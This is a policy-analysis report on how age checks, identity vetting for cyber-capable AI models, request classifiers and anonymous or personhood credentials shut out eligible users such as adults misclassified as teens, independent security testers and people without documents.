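Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, lets companies that offer companion chatbots choose between determining each user's age and applying the children's rules to everybody. Companies that determine age start with the age bracket that the user's phone operating system or app store sends. From July 2027, a service open to minors must by default limit them to an hour per session and two hours a day, switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and stop sending notifications. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from diagnosing or treating illness, unless regulators have approved the chatbot as a medical device.

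Only a parent can change those defaults, and they stay in place if no parent's account is linked. An adult wrongly classified as a minor has no parent to ask, so she could get out of a two-hour daily limit only by proving her age. Mistakes that are now an irritation would be much more serious for her.

Using the app store's signal should spare many adults from having their age guessed from their behaviour. But one wrong birth date in an Apple or Google account could then give every chatbot a person installs the wrong age for her, as it already can with Claude.

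The law gives companies a financial incentive to err toward treating users as children. The state can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, while the law sets no penalty for treating an adult as a child. Companies must publish a high-level account of how they identify likely minors, and large companies must commission independent audits from 2029, but neither provision requires them to disclose how many adults they mistake for minors.

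Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, after an investigation that its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had widened to consider criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked a state court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

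If the court agreed, OpenAI could no longer put Florida users whose age is in doubt into the teen version. It would have to let them in as adults or shut them out. If it shut them out, adults wrongly flagged as minors would lose access, as they do on Claude. Common Sense Media's demand that OpenAI keep all teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safer would have the same side effect nationwide.

### Adults who use a chatbot in a crisis

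Some adults turn to chatbots for help with illness, abuse or suicidal thoughts. Nobody appears to have measured what happens to them when software wrongly classifies them as teenagers, so the evidence is indirect.

Users in the teen version can still ask ordinary health questions, such as about a drug or a symptom, because OpenAI's list of restricted content does not include them. But the January list did include depictions of self-harm, and OpenAI says the teen version handles some topics with extra care. An adult placed in the teen version could therefore get a more guarded answer if she describes her own injuries or an assault in plain terms. Some of the limits may also benefit lonely adults, such as having a chatbot that suggests breaks and does not pretend to have feelings.

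The teen version's handling of emergencies is worrying for anyone placed in it. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it necessary, and some protections had got worse. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes an hour of talk about self-harm that triggered no alert to the linked parent. OpenAI disputed the method and said that links between parent and teen accounts take several hours to become active, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* (송, 2026).

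The tests compared teen accounts at two dates, not teen accounts with adult ones, so neither result shows that adults are worse off in the teen version. Common Sense Media could largely answer whether they are by running the same crisis and health prompts on accounts registered to adults, which its testers already have.

The loss is clearer when an account is closed. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests that involved a clear risk and refused only 0.075% of harmless ones. Common Sense Media advises teenagers against using Claude for emotional support, but found that it offers crisis resources when a user shows signs of self-harm. A person whose account is disabled loses this support from Claude, though they can still call a helpline or open another chatbot, and most people probably would. A blind user who relies on AI to describe images may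 also lose those descriptions.

California's limits will also make it worse for an adult to be put in the teen version by mistake. The two-hour daily maximum has no exception for users in distress, although companies must separately have a crisis protocol that refers young users to a helpline. An adult with a long illness who relies on the chatbot to remember her symptoms and medicines would lose that memory by default. A company could avoid the worst of this by giving wrongly flagged adults a few weeks to prove their age before the limits apply, but the law contains no such grace period, and its penalties give companies little reason to ask for one.

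## Identity checks for AI models with cyberattack skills

To get a leading AI model's full help with hacking, a user has to prove her identity, not just her age, and for the riskiest work her employer has to prove its professional standing. OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted access programmes that give vetted users abilities the companies withhold from everyone else. They intend these abilities for defenders, who look for security flaws in order to fix them. A defender who cannot pass the check can still use the ordinary model, but it will not help with tasks that attackers could misuse.

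### One skill, two uses

A security tester reads a program's code for mistakes, picks one that looks dangerous, and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to break in. If the exploit works, she knows the flaw is real and urgent, and she writes a patch to fix it. An attacker does the same work but doesn't write the patch. The main difference is whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, and an AI model usually cannot tell that from the request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists penetration testing (an authorised attack that looks for weak points), vulnerability research and malware analysis among the skills that both defenders and attackers use.

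Until recently, few people had these skills. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was 16 years old and was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

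Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in their own software. But by default Anthropic blocks requests that could help attackers as well as defenders, and defenders who need that help have to apply for an exception.

### From Verified Organization to Daybreak

OpenAI began with a fairly light check on businesses. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization, which developers had to complete before using its upcoming models in their own software, according to heise online's *AI access only with verification*. One representative of the organisation had to show a government ID, and each person could do this only once every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small number of developers had broken its rules. It accepted IDs from about 200 countries, but not every organisation was eligible.

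In early 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable at cybersecurity. Monitoring software looked for suspicious requests and passed them to an older, weaker model. Affected users could regain access to the new model by proving their identity in a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, though OpenAI hoped very few would need to do this.

The programme, now called Daybreak, requires much more. According to OpenAI, an individual must have an eligible paid plan, be in a region where Daybreak is available, and pass an identity check showing that she is at least 18. She must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a strict login setting, and register a hardware security key, a small device that she connects to her computer or phone to log in. OpenAI first gave existing users until 1 September 2026 to register a key, then extended the deadline to 1 October.

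The key has to meet the FIDO2 standard and prove its model with a signed statement, much as a phone does in device attestation. A login stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI currently refuses two FIDO2 models, TrustKey's T110 and T120, so their owners have to buy another key. Yubico, a key manufacturer, sells its keys to OpenAI's users at a discount and extended the offer to more countries as the requirement took effect.

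Applicants have to pay for the plan and the key before they can start the identity check, without knowing whether they will pass. If they fail, the system may let them try again. OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it.

Users can also lose access later. Someone who loses her only approved key loses her Daybreak approval with it, and has to prove her identity again after replacing the key. Someone who loses every login method and her recovery keys may lose her whole account. Forrester, a technology consultancy, warns in *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* that the keys bring new costs and are awkward in emergencies. OpenAI once removed a number of individual users because of its own technical error. It apologised, but told them to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of approval.

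Those who pass get Daybreak Blue, the lower of two levels. It makes two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, less likely to refuse security work, but OpenAI's more capable Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Astra becomes less likely to refuse only under Daybreak Red, which needs separate approval. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval in addition to that.

### Anthropic's identity check and three levels of access

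Anthropic, like OpenAI, uses the verification company Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic refuses temporary paper IDs, which shuts out people whose replacement card is still in the post. It also refuses mobile driving licences, although these can carry the issuing authority's electronic signature, which is harder to forge than the appearance of a plastic card. The rule probably reflects what the checking software can read.

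The identity check is part of the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic reorganised into three levels in October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and writing exploits. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and payment networks between banks, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

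| Individual applicants | OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Anthropic Defense Access |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Eligible paid plan | Any paid plan |
| Identity | Identity check; adults only | Physical photo ID, sometimes with a selfie; adults only |
| Login | Approved hardware key | A second login step, which must resist phishing from 15 December 2026 |
| Location | Some regions excluded | Supported locations only |
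| Time to a decision | Varies | Target of two days |
| After a refusal | Another try only if the system offers one | Reapply after seven days |

Anthropic's individual route is easier to enter and retry. Applicants whose ID check fails get several attempts and can then use an online form to ask staff to review their case.

### How often the right person fails

Neither company publishes how often its identity check rejects genuine applicants. The closest evidence is the US General Services Administration (GSA) test of five document-and-selfie products. Four rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of genuine users on average, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. Fatima and colleagues counted rejections for any reason, including a blurred picture, a document the software could not validate, or a face that it failed to match or judged not to be live.

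The product with an average rejection rate of 15.8% rejected more than 21.3% of both Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones. The one that averaged 14.6% rejected fewer than 9.7% of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. Three other products came close to the researchers' limit for unequal treatment of the darkest-skinned group, which had only 576 people.

These rates are only a rough guide to what Daybreak and Claude applicants experience. According to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024), a government document about the study named six possible vendors, and Persona was not among them. The participants used mostly American state and territorial cards, while Persona has to read documents from most of the world. Applicants may do better than the participants did, because security professionals are probably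 better than most people at using an app and real applicants can often try again.

Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and open-source maintainers will need advanced AI security tools. If 200,000 genuine applicants took an ID check that wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, 21,000 would fail on the first try. If they all tried again and the second result were independent of the first, only about 2,200 would fail twice.

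Some people, however, fail the check repeatedly. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a bug bounty hunter (someone companies pay for reporting flaws) named Alenezi describes trying about ten times with a Saudi national ID and passport. Another user in the thread, from South Korea, reports more than 100 failed attempts to photograph a national ID. The system then refused to start another check, even though the user had since obtained a passport. Both countries are on OpenAI's general list of supported countries, but Daybreak may cover fewer. These complaints cannot show how common the problem is, but they describe what happens when a check has no working fallback.

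The GSA study also doesn't show how secure the products are, because the researchers did not report how many impostors each one accepted. They point out that even a 10% rejection rate has to be compared with the alternatives. Visiting an office is less convenient, and relying on a name, birth date and social security number is easier to cheat. They expect rejections to fall if the software can check the document against official records, such as a state licensing office's.

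### Who got Claude Mythos first

Before individuals could apply for Mythos, Anthropic chose organisations to receive it through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

| Date (2026) | Membership | Location |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners besides Anthropic and more than 40 others | The 11 named partners are all based in the United States |
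| 2 June | About 150 more, for a total of about 200 | The new members are in more than 15 countries |
| 6 October | Existing members move to Specialized Access; no new total | The United States and abroad |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June expansion added power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access. Still, most countries probably had no member organization.

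About 200 members would be 0.1% of 200,000 defenders, but the programme's effects were wider than that because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small clinic in Peru gets the patch without access to Mythos. The clinic gets no such benefit for the appointment system that a local programmer wrote for it.

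At first the members could not freely share what they found either. In May 2026 lawmakers and others objected that this restriction could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage, according to Quartz (2026). Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop a member from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic loosened its rules to let members share key information outside the programme.

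Membership can also be a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now affects competition between security companies, which once depended on talent, data and infrastructure. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access to Mythos months before most of their smaller rivals could apply for it.

### Defenders who are still left out

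Independent researchers are much better off than in April because they can now get Mythos through Defense Access. They still cannot get Red Team Access, even if writing exploits is their job. They can look for flaws on their own behalf and report them under a company's bug bounty rules, but they need separate approval from Anthropic to use the programme for client work. On the application for that approval, Anthropic asks for the name and title of a company officer who takes responsibility, which a freelancer may struggle to provide.

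Small testing firms can apply for Red Team Access, but they need the kind of evidence that large firms already have. A firm qualifies more easily if it holds a recognised accreditation or has recently received public credit for finding a flaw. Without such proof, it must have been registered for at least a year, describe its services publicly, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent test report, client reference or similar document. A self-employed tester cannot qualify this way, even with ten years' experience, because the firm needs two certified testers. The firm must also run background checks on staff, control its own devices and buy an Enterprise or pay-per-use plan, because Anthropic's cheaper Team plan includes only Defense Access.

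Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks but is taking longer because of high demand. Most small clinics and councils hire outside testers, so delays and refusals affect them too. From 15 December, Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived access codes for software that connects to Claude. This removes a common target for thieves, but an organisation without a technical team may struggle to replace the codes.

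Organisations in some countries cannot get access however well they document their work. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak everywhere, and Anthropic can ban accounts created in unsupported locations. Anthropic also considers the legal environment an organisation operates in, and the risk that somebody will divert the abilities to another use or that a government will force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

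These concerns are reasonable, since a state that can force a hospital to lend it an account could use the account for attacks. But the hospital's engineer cannot disprove the suspicion, and its patients are as exposed to cyberattacks as those of any other hospital. An exclusion rate based on the companies' rules would not count her, because the companies do not intend to let her in.

An opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, argues that selective access gives poorer countries less warning and less time to prepare for the same attacks. It proposes that these countries pool early warnings and run joint exercises. The argument is weaker for widely used software, because Glasswing's patches are published, but not for local banking or government systems that no Glasswing member maintains.

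Access can also end for everyone at once. Anthropic posted a statement on its website about a US government export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. By late August the company was offering scans by Mythos 5, but defenders abroad have reason to doubt that they can rely on the model.

### Time and accountability

The main argument for vetting is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have equally strong models. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If defenders fix a flaw before then, attackers can't use it against updated machines. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in about two months.

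Some evidence suggests that defenders used the time. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports an early November speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Public models can find flaws too, so the speech does not show how many of these patches came from trusted access programmes.

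The other argument for identity checks is accountability. Somebody who has shown a passport risks more by misusing the model than somebody with a throwaway email address, and the company can stop that person from returning under a new name. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists deterrence and easier tracking among the expected benefits. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

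Criminals have a strong motive to steal an account with reduced safeguards. An identity check at sign-up doesn't stop a thief who later learns the password, but if the account requires a hardware key, the thief needs that too. This is a good reason to ask for a key, but it doesn't justify denying a human reviewer to someone whose ID repeatedly fails.

Both arguments get stronger as models improve. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations on 1 December to reassess their risks after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The testers had not planted a flaw in it.

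### What attackers were using in November

On 24 November, the NCSC also said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, software that carries out a long series of steps by itself (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers were already combining freely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

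Identity checks have no effect on open models, because anyone can download one and run it on their own or rented computers. Resellers, however, sell access to a company's model through accounts that somebody had to open, and identity checks and hardware keys can make those accounts harder to collect and share. The NCSC does not say whether any of the resold access had reduced safeguards. If it came from ordinary accounts, checks that apply only to cyber programmes would not have stopped it.

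The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So the attackers were not using AI to find unknown flaws, which is the ability AI companies guard most closely. The November evidence doesn't show whether vetting kept this ability from them or they had no need for it because so many organisations left passwords exposed and systems unpatched.

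At present, a council locked out by an identity check can still use a public model, with no ID or key, to find a forgotten access code or an unprotected connection. It can also run the same open models as the attackers. The check seems to hurt it more when it has to prove that a complicated flaw is exploitable, or when attackers start to use unpublished flaws. The check does net harm if the defenders it locks out would have prevented more damage than the attackers it stops would have caused.

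Forrester expects some users to respond to identity checks by switching to AI services that don't require them or by running their own models. Defenders who do this usually end up with a weaker tool, and the company they left can no longer see their work, including any misuse.

### Judging the request instead of the person

OpenAI and Anthropic already use a safeguard that needs no identity documents. A classifier, a smaller program trained to recognise dangerous requests, checks each request and can let it through, block it or send it to a weaker model. In early 2026 OpenAI planned to move from checking accounts to checking requests in most cases, because it recognised that its identity programme would not suit everyone. Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that is available to the general public but blocks cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well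 as defenders.

Screening requests with classifiers lets in far more people than checking identities. A student without a passport can ask Fable 5 to explain a bug in her code, and a company in a small town can have it review its website. A classifier can also stop a vetted user who turns malicious, which an identity check at sign-up cannot do. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep some classifiers running for approved users, although both acknowledge that the classifiers still block legitimate work.

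A request doesn't show whether the user has permission to test a system. "Check whether this server is vulnerable" is a routine task for the server's administrator but could be the start of a break-in for someone else. A classifier given only the text of the request has to refuse both or help both, and attackers can lie about their purpose. An identity check adds information when a task is ambiguous, but a passport proves only who someone is, not which systems they may test.

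Low overall error rates can hide a heavy burden on security professionals. OpenAI expected its rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic. But if security testers made 0.2% of all requests and the classifier flagged 0.1%, it could be flagging half of the testers' requests while affecting almost no one else. OpenAI shows users when it has rerouted a request and lets them report mistakes. If it published figures from these notices and reports, they could be used to calculate the real rate for testers.

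### Delivering the patch instead of the model

A company can also give defenders a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. If a hospital buys a tool that runs Mythos in the background and returns only suggested patches, its staff can't tell the model to write an exploit, so they don't need to pass Anthropic's cyber vetting.

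Anthropic applies this idea in three ways:

| Route | What the customer receives | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | A list of flaws in its own code, with severity ratings and suggested fixes | In public testing for Enterprise customers |
| Managed service | A finished report or patch from a vetted security firm, whose staff run the model | Open to applications from firms |
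| Constrained product | The output of a defensive tool that the customer cannot steer | Open to applications from firms, for defensive work |

Access is widening, but as of October Anthropic had not yet opened applications for the third route, which covers products that let customers give the model their own instructions.

This design probably does the most for small organisations, because one vetted firm can serve hundreds of clients that would never have passed the vetting themselves. The firm also takes on the burden of proof and can spread the cost across its clients. But Claude Security currently requires an Enterprise plan, and the price of a managed service depends on the firm that sells it. Independent researchers gain less, because they need to ask follow-up questions and test their own ideas, which a fixed report doesn't allow.

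A description of an unpatched flaw is also useful to an attacker, especially if the code is public and many organisations run it. It is less dangerous than a working exploit, which takes further skill to write. Anthropic says that Claude Security scans code the customer owns, and that a person must approve every patch. Those rules are a good start, but how much they protect depends on how reliably Anthropic confirms ownership.

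### Paying for open-source repairs

Much of the software that companies depend on is open source, and volunteers maintain a large part of it. They may have no employer to vouch for them, no budget for a paid plan and no time to apply. In April 2026, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security bodies, with $2.5 million going to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August it added a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that patch open-source projects or automate the scanning and patching of their code.

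Maintainers benefit from this money even if they never prove their identity to an AI company, because a foundation can pass the vetting and send them the fixes. Anthropic reported in June that the main bottleneck was now confirming, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them, and the money also helps with that work. If thousands more researchers could use the models to scan the same projects, volunteers would receive thousands more reports, many of them duplicates. Shutting out some of those researchers therefore reduces security less than their number suggests, provided that somebody else scans the code.

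That condition is more likely to hold for famous projects than for obscure ones. Anthropic is starting with a small number of large grants, and its credits cover the use of a model but not volunteers' time. A maintainer whose library is used by a few hundred companies may get neither a grant nor a foundation's attention. She can apply for Defense Access herself, or for Anthropic's separate programme for open-source maintainers. If her ID fails, a foundation that already knows her work could vouch for her, but Anthropic's list of accepted documents doesn't include such references.

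## Anonymous credentials and other ways to prove eligibility

Some people have an accepted document but will not show it to a website. In Ofcom's survey, nearly all the British pornography users who had declined an age check gave a reason to do with personal data. An anonymous credential, a digital proof of one fact that does not reveal who the holder is, would remove much of that objection. It would do less for people without documents, because an issuer normally checks a document before issuing the credential.

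### Why people hold back their documents

On 1 September 2026 KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported that a new service on the dark web was selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, including that of the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The scans came from IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks documents for car-rental firms, cannabis shops and entertainment venues. Staff scan a customer's card at the door, and IDScan stores the scan in the cloud for use on later visits. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, points out that the company also checks ages for technology companies.

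Nobody outside the gang knows how many people's data it stole. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reports that IDScan gave Illinois's attorney general a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people. IDScan said the hackers had access for about five months, while the sellers claimed it was more than a year. If both IDScan's estimate and the reported total of scans were right, each victim would have 10 to 12 licence scans in the collection, which seems a lot for rental cars and cannabis shops. IDScan had not seen the full set, because the thieves wanted payment for it, so its estimate is best read as a minimum.

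In a smaller theft in 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users who had complied with the chat service's age rules, according to Fortune (2026). Discord said the hackers had broken into a contractor, 5CA, and that the theft affected only people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams.

American laws steer people towards this kind of check. Liu and Scheffler's *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with age-check laws, 16 of which expressly accept traditional identity documents. Eighteen states forbid companies to keep personal information after the check, and five forbid keeping it at any time. Those bans limit what a thief can find in storage, but they would not stop a thief who copies scans as they arrive. The sellers of the IDScan data claimed to do this, and their stock of licences grew by nearly 400,000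 in one day.

Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that in November six members of Congress from both parties wrote to several verification companies demanding details of how they protect customers' data. Masnick's conclusion that "There is no safe age verification" is a fair warning about document scans, and refusing to send one is quite reasonable. But it goes too far if it covers every method, since a site that never receives a name or a picture cannot lose either.

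### How the credential works

Suppose that Amina, who is 34, wants to watch a film on a site for adults, and that her bank issues age credentials.

1. Her phone generates a secret number and keeps it.
2. She logs in to her bank, which already knows her date of birth. The bank signs a digital statement that the holder of this secret is over 18, without seeing the secret itself.
3. Weeks later the film site asks for proof that she is over 18 and sends a random number.
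4. Her phone calculates a proof from the secret, the bank's signature and the random number.
5. The site checks the proof against the bank's published key and lets her in. It never contacts the bank.

As in device attestation, the random number keeps anyone from reusing an old proof.

Lueks and colleagues name three properties that such a credential needs to protect her. Selective disclosure lets the phone show one fact from a credential that holds many, so the site learns that she is over 18 but not her birthday. Issuer unlinkability means that the bank cannot find out where she uses the credential. Verifier unlinkability means that sites cannot recognise her from her proofs, so two sites that compared their records could not tell that the same woman had visited both.

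The strongest designs get all three from a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A toy version with small numbers shows how this is possible. Amina's secret is 6. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 2⁶, which is 64, becomes 18, and that number is public. Her phone has to show that it holds the 6 without sending it.

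| Step | What happens | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The phone picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ | 8 |
| Challenge | The site picks a random number | 2 |
| Answer | The phone works out 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 and sends the remainder after division by 11 | 4 |
| Check | The site compares 2⁴ with 8 × 18² | None; both come to 16 |

(The phone divides by 11 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic.)

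A phone that did not know the secret could prepare an answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges, so it would cheat successfully about once in 11 tries. Real systems use numbers more than 70 digits long, which makes the chance negligible and stops anyone from working out the secret from the public number. The site learns nothing about the secret from the exchange because it could have made up the same numbers alone. For example, it could choose the challenge 2 and the answer 4, then calculate that the opening had to be 8.

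In the toy version, Amina would show every site the same public number, 18, so sites could use it to link her visits, as they could with a username. With a full credential, her phone proves that it knows a secret, that the bank's signature covers the secret and that the signed age is high enough, without showing the signature or the public number.

Developers often prefer a simpler method, in which the bank issues the phone a batch of single-use vouchers, each with its own serial number and a statement that the holder is over 18. Sites cannot link two visits, because each uses a new voucher. But the bank could keep a list showing that voucher 417 went to Amina. If a site's records leaked, or a court ordered the site to hand them over, the bank could match the serial number to its list and learn what she watched. Lueks and colleagues therefore rate batches as less private.

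Another approach creates the proof directly from the data in a modern passport or identity card, with no issuer in between. Google proposed such a system in 2025. Lueks and colleagues consider it highly complex and say that other cryptographers have yet to verify it.

### What a credential does to the exclusion rate

The Knight-Georgetown Institute says digital IDs with zero-knowledge proofs have the same limits on availability as ordinary digital IDs. The user needs the underlying document and a device that can load it. A credential can therefore raise the share of people who attempt a check while lowering the share who can complete one.

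In the earlier example of 1,000 eligible users, the exclusion rate was 27.3%, and 90 of the people shut out held an accepted document but refused the check. If all 90 were willing to use an anonymous credential, and it covered as many people as the old check, the rate would fall to 18.8%. But suppose that one in ten document holders has no phone that can store the credential. If the site accepted only the credential, the rate would be 26.9%, almost unchanged. If the site kept the old check for people without such a phone, the rate would be 19.6%. Nearly all the benefit depends on offering the credential alongside the old check.

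### The EU's app and wallet

The EU's age-verification app proves only that the holder is old enough. The European Digital Identity Wallet, which each member state must offer to citizens and residents, will also hold identity data and other official documents. Countries can release the app by itself or build it into their wallets. Ireland, France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain and Cyprus were working on the second option in the spring, according to Mobile ID World's *EU Clears Anonymous Age Verification App for Deployment*.

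Every EU member state has until 24 December 2026 to launch a wallet, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a vendor's tracker covering 37 jurisdictions, still showed three wallets in production in late October, with eight in public pilots and 22 in closed ones. Security certification is also behind. The EU's cybersecurity agency wrote early in the year that no standard for it would be available by December, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*.

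Lueks and colleagues say that the EU's wallet framework requires selective disclosure and both kinds of unlinkability. They object that the interim app, which they call a "mini wallet" and which five countries were piloting in March, does not guarantee unlinkability. The European Commission (2026) calls the app completely anonymous. The disagreement is probably about whom the user needs anonymity from. A proof without a name or birth date keeps her anonymous to the website. But if the issuer can recognise its own proofs, she also has to trust it not to keep a list of them and never to see the website's records. That is a lot of trust when the issuer may be her government and the site may be pornographic, and she cannot check whether it is deserved.

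The Commission says people set up the app with a passport or an identity card, so the app has the same document requirement as its issuer. Its privacy protections don't help an undocumented migrant or a homeless man who has lost his papers. They also don't help an adult without a suitable phone, whatever the publishers decide about Google's device checks. Children may be the largest group affected. Under the EU's planned ban on social media for under-13s, a 13-year-old would need a document of her own to prove she is old enough. Burt reports that the proposed KIDS Act would extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services.

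Estonia's information system authority (RIA) says in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that using the wallet is voluntary and that Estonians can go on using an ID card or Mobile-ID. This protects them when they deal with public offices but helps much less if a private site accepts only the wallet.

The Commission does not expect its age verification app to stop a determined teenager. A senior official said it could be bypassed with tools such as VPNs and called it a barrier against "unintended exposure", according to TechRepublic's *EU Declares New Digital Age Verification App Ready for Deployment*. If the aim is to prevent accidental exposure, a publisher has little reason to turn away an adult because her document or phone is unusual.

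### Personhood credentials

An age credential does not need to be scarce. If Amina gets one from her bank and another from her health insurer, both show only that she is an adult. A credential meant to keep out bots must be scarce, because someone who could collect thousands of them could run thousands of accounts.

Researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations proposed a credential for this case in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024). It shows only that its holder is a real person, and each issuer gives at most one to each eligible person. The holder has a separate pseudonym on each site, which stays the same when she returns but cannot be matched with her pseudonyms elsewhere, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. Roughly speaking, the phone calculates the pseudonym from its secret and the name of the site.

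The proposal relies on software being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. It could do neither in 2024, and the proposal's designers expected both to remain hard. An issuer could therefore require a visit to an office or build on existing identification, such as a passport or tax number. Governments, companies and charities could all issue credentials.

How many people this would shut out depends on the issuer. An issuer that relies on passports excludes everyone without one, and an issuer that requires a visit excludes people who cannot travel. Adler and colleagues treat fair access as one of the main problems to solve and favour several issuers, so that nobody depends on just one. Having several issuers slightly weakens the limit on how many credentials a person can hold. With ten issuers, a person could hold ten credentials, but a spammer who wants 100,000 accounts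 would still need 10,000 people to cooperate.

The obvious attack is to pay people for their credentials. A credential can show that a real person signed up, but not that the same person is using it now. Expiry dates and repeat checks make a bought credential less valuable, but they also give every honest holder another chance to fail a check.

Limiting each person to one pseudonym per site would also make a mistaken ban harder to get around. Today, someone banned by mistake can open another account with a new email address. Under the limit, the site would recognise her each time, which is also what makes the design useful against abusers. A site that adopts such credentials therefore needs a better appeals process.

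### World's iris scan

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest attempt to build something like this without identity documents. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. A person visits an Orb, a spherical camera that photographs both irises and converts the images into a numerical code. If the code matches nobody already enrolled, the person's phone receives a World ID, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to show websites that its holder is a unique person. By default the Orb does not keep the pictures, and since 2024 World has split the iris codes into encrypted fragments held by separate organisations.

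By spring 2025 Orbs had scanned about 12 million people, or roughly 0.2% of the world's adults. People without a passport, bank account or fixed address can get a World ID, which is an advantage over the EU app. They still need a smartphone, an Orb within reach and irises that the camera can read. Eye disease, injury or a missing iris may rule them out, and people under 18 are not eligible.

Checking for duplicates also creates a risk of false rejection that grows with success. Let *f* be the chance that two different people's codes match by accident. A newcomer facing *N* enrolled people is wrongly rejected as a duplicate with probability

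P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

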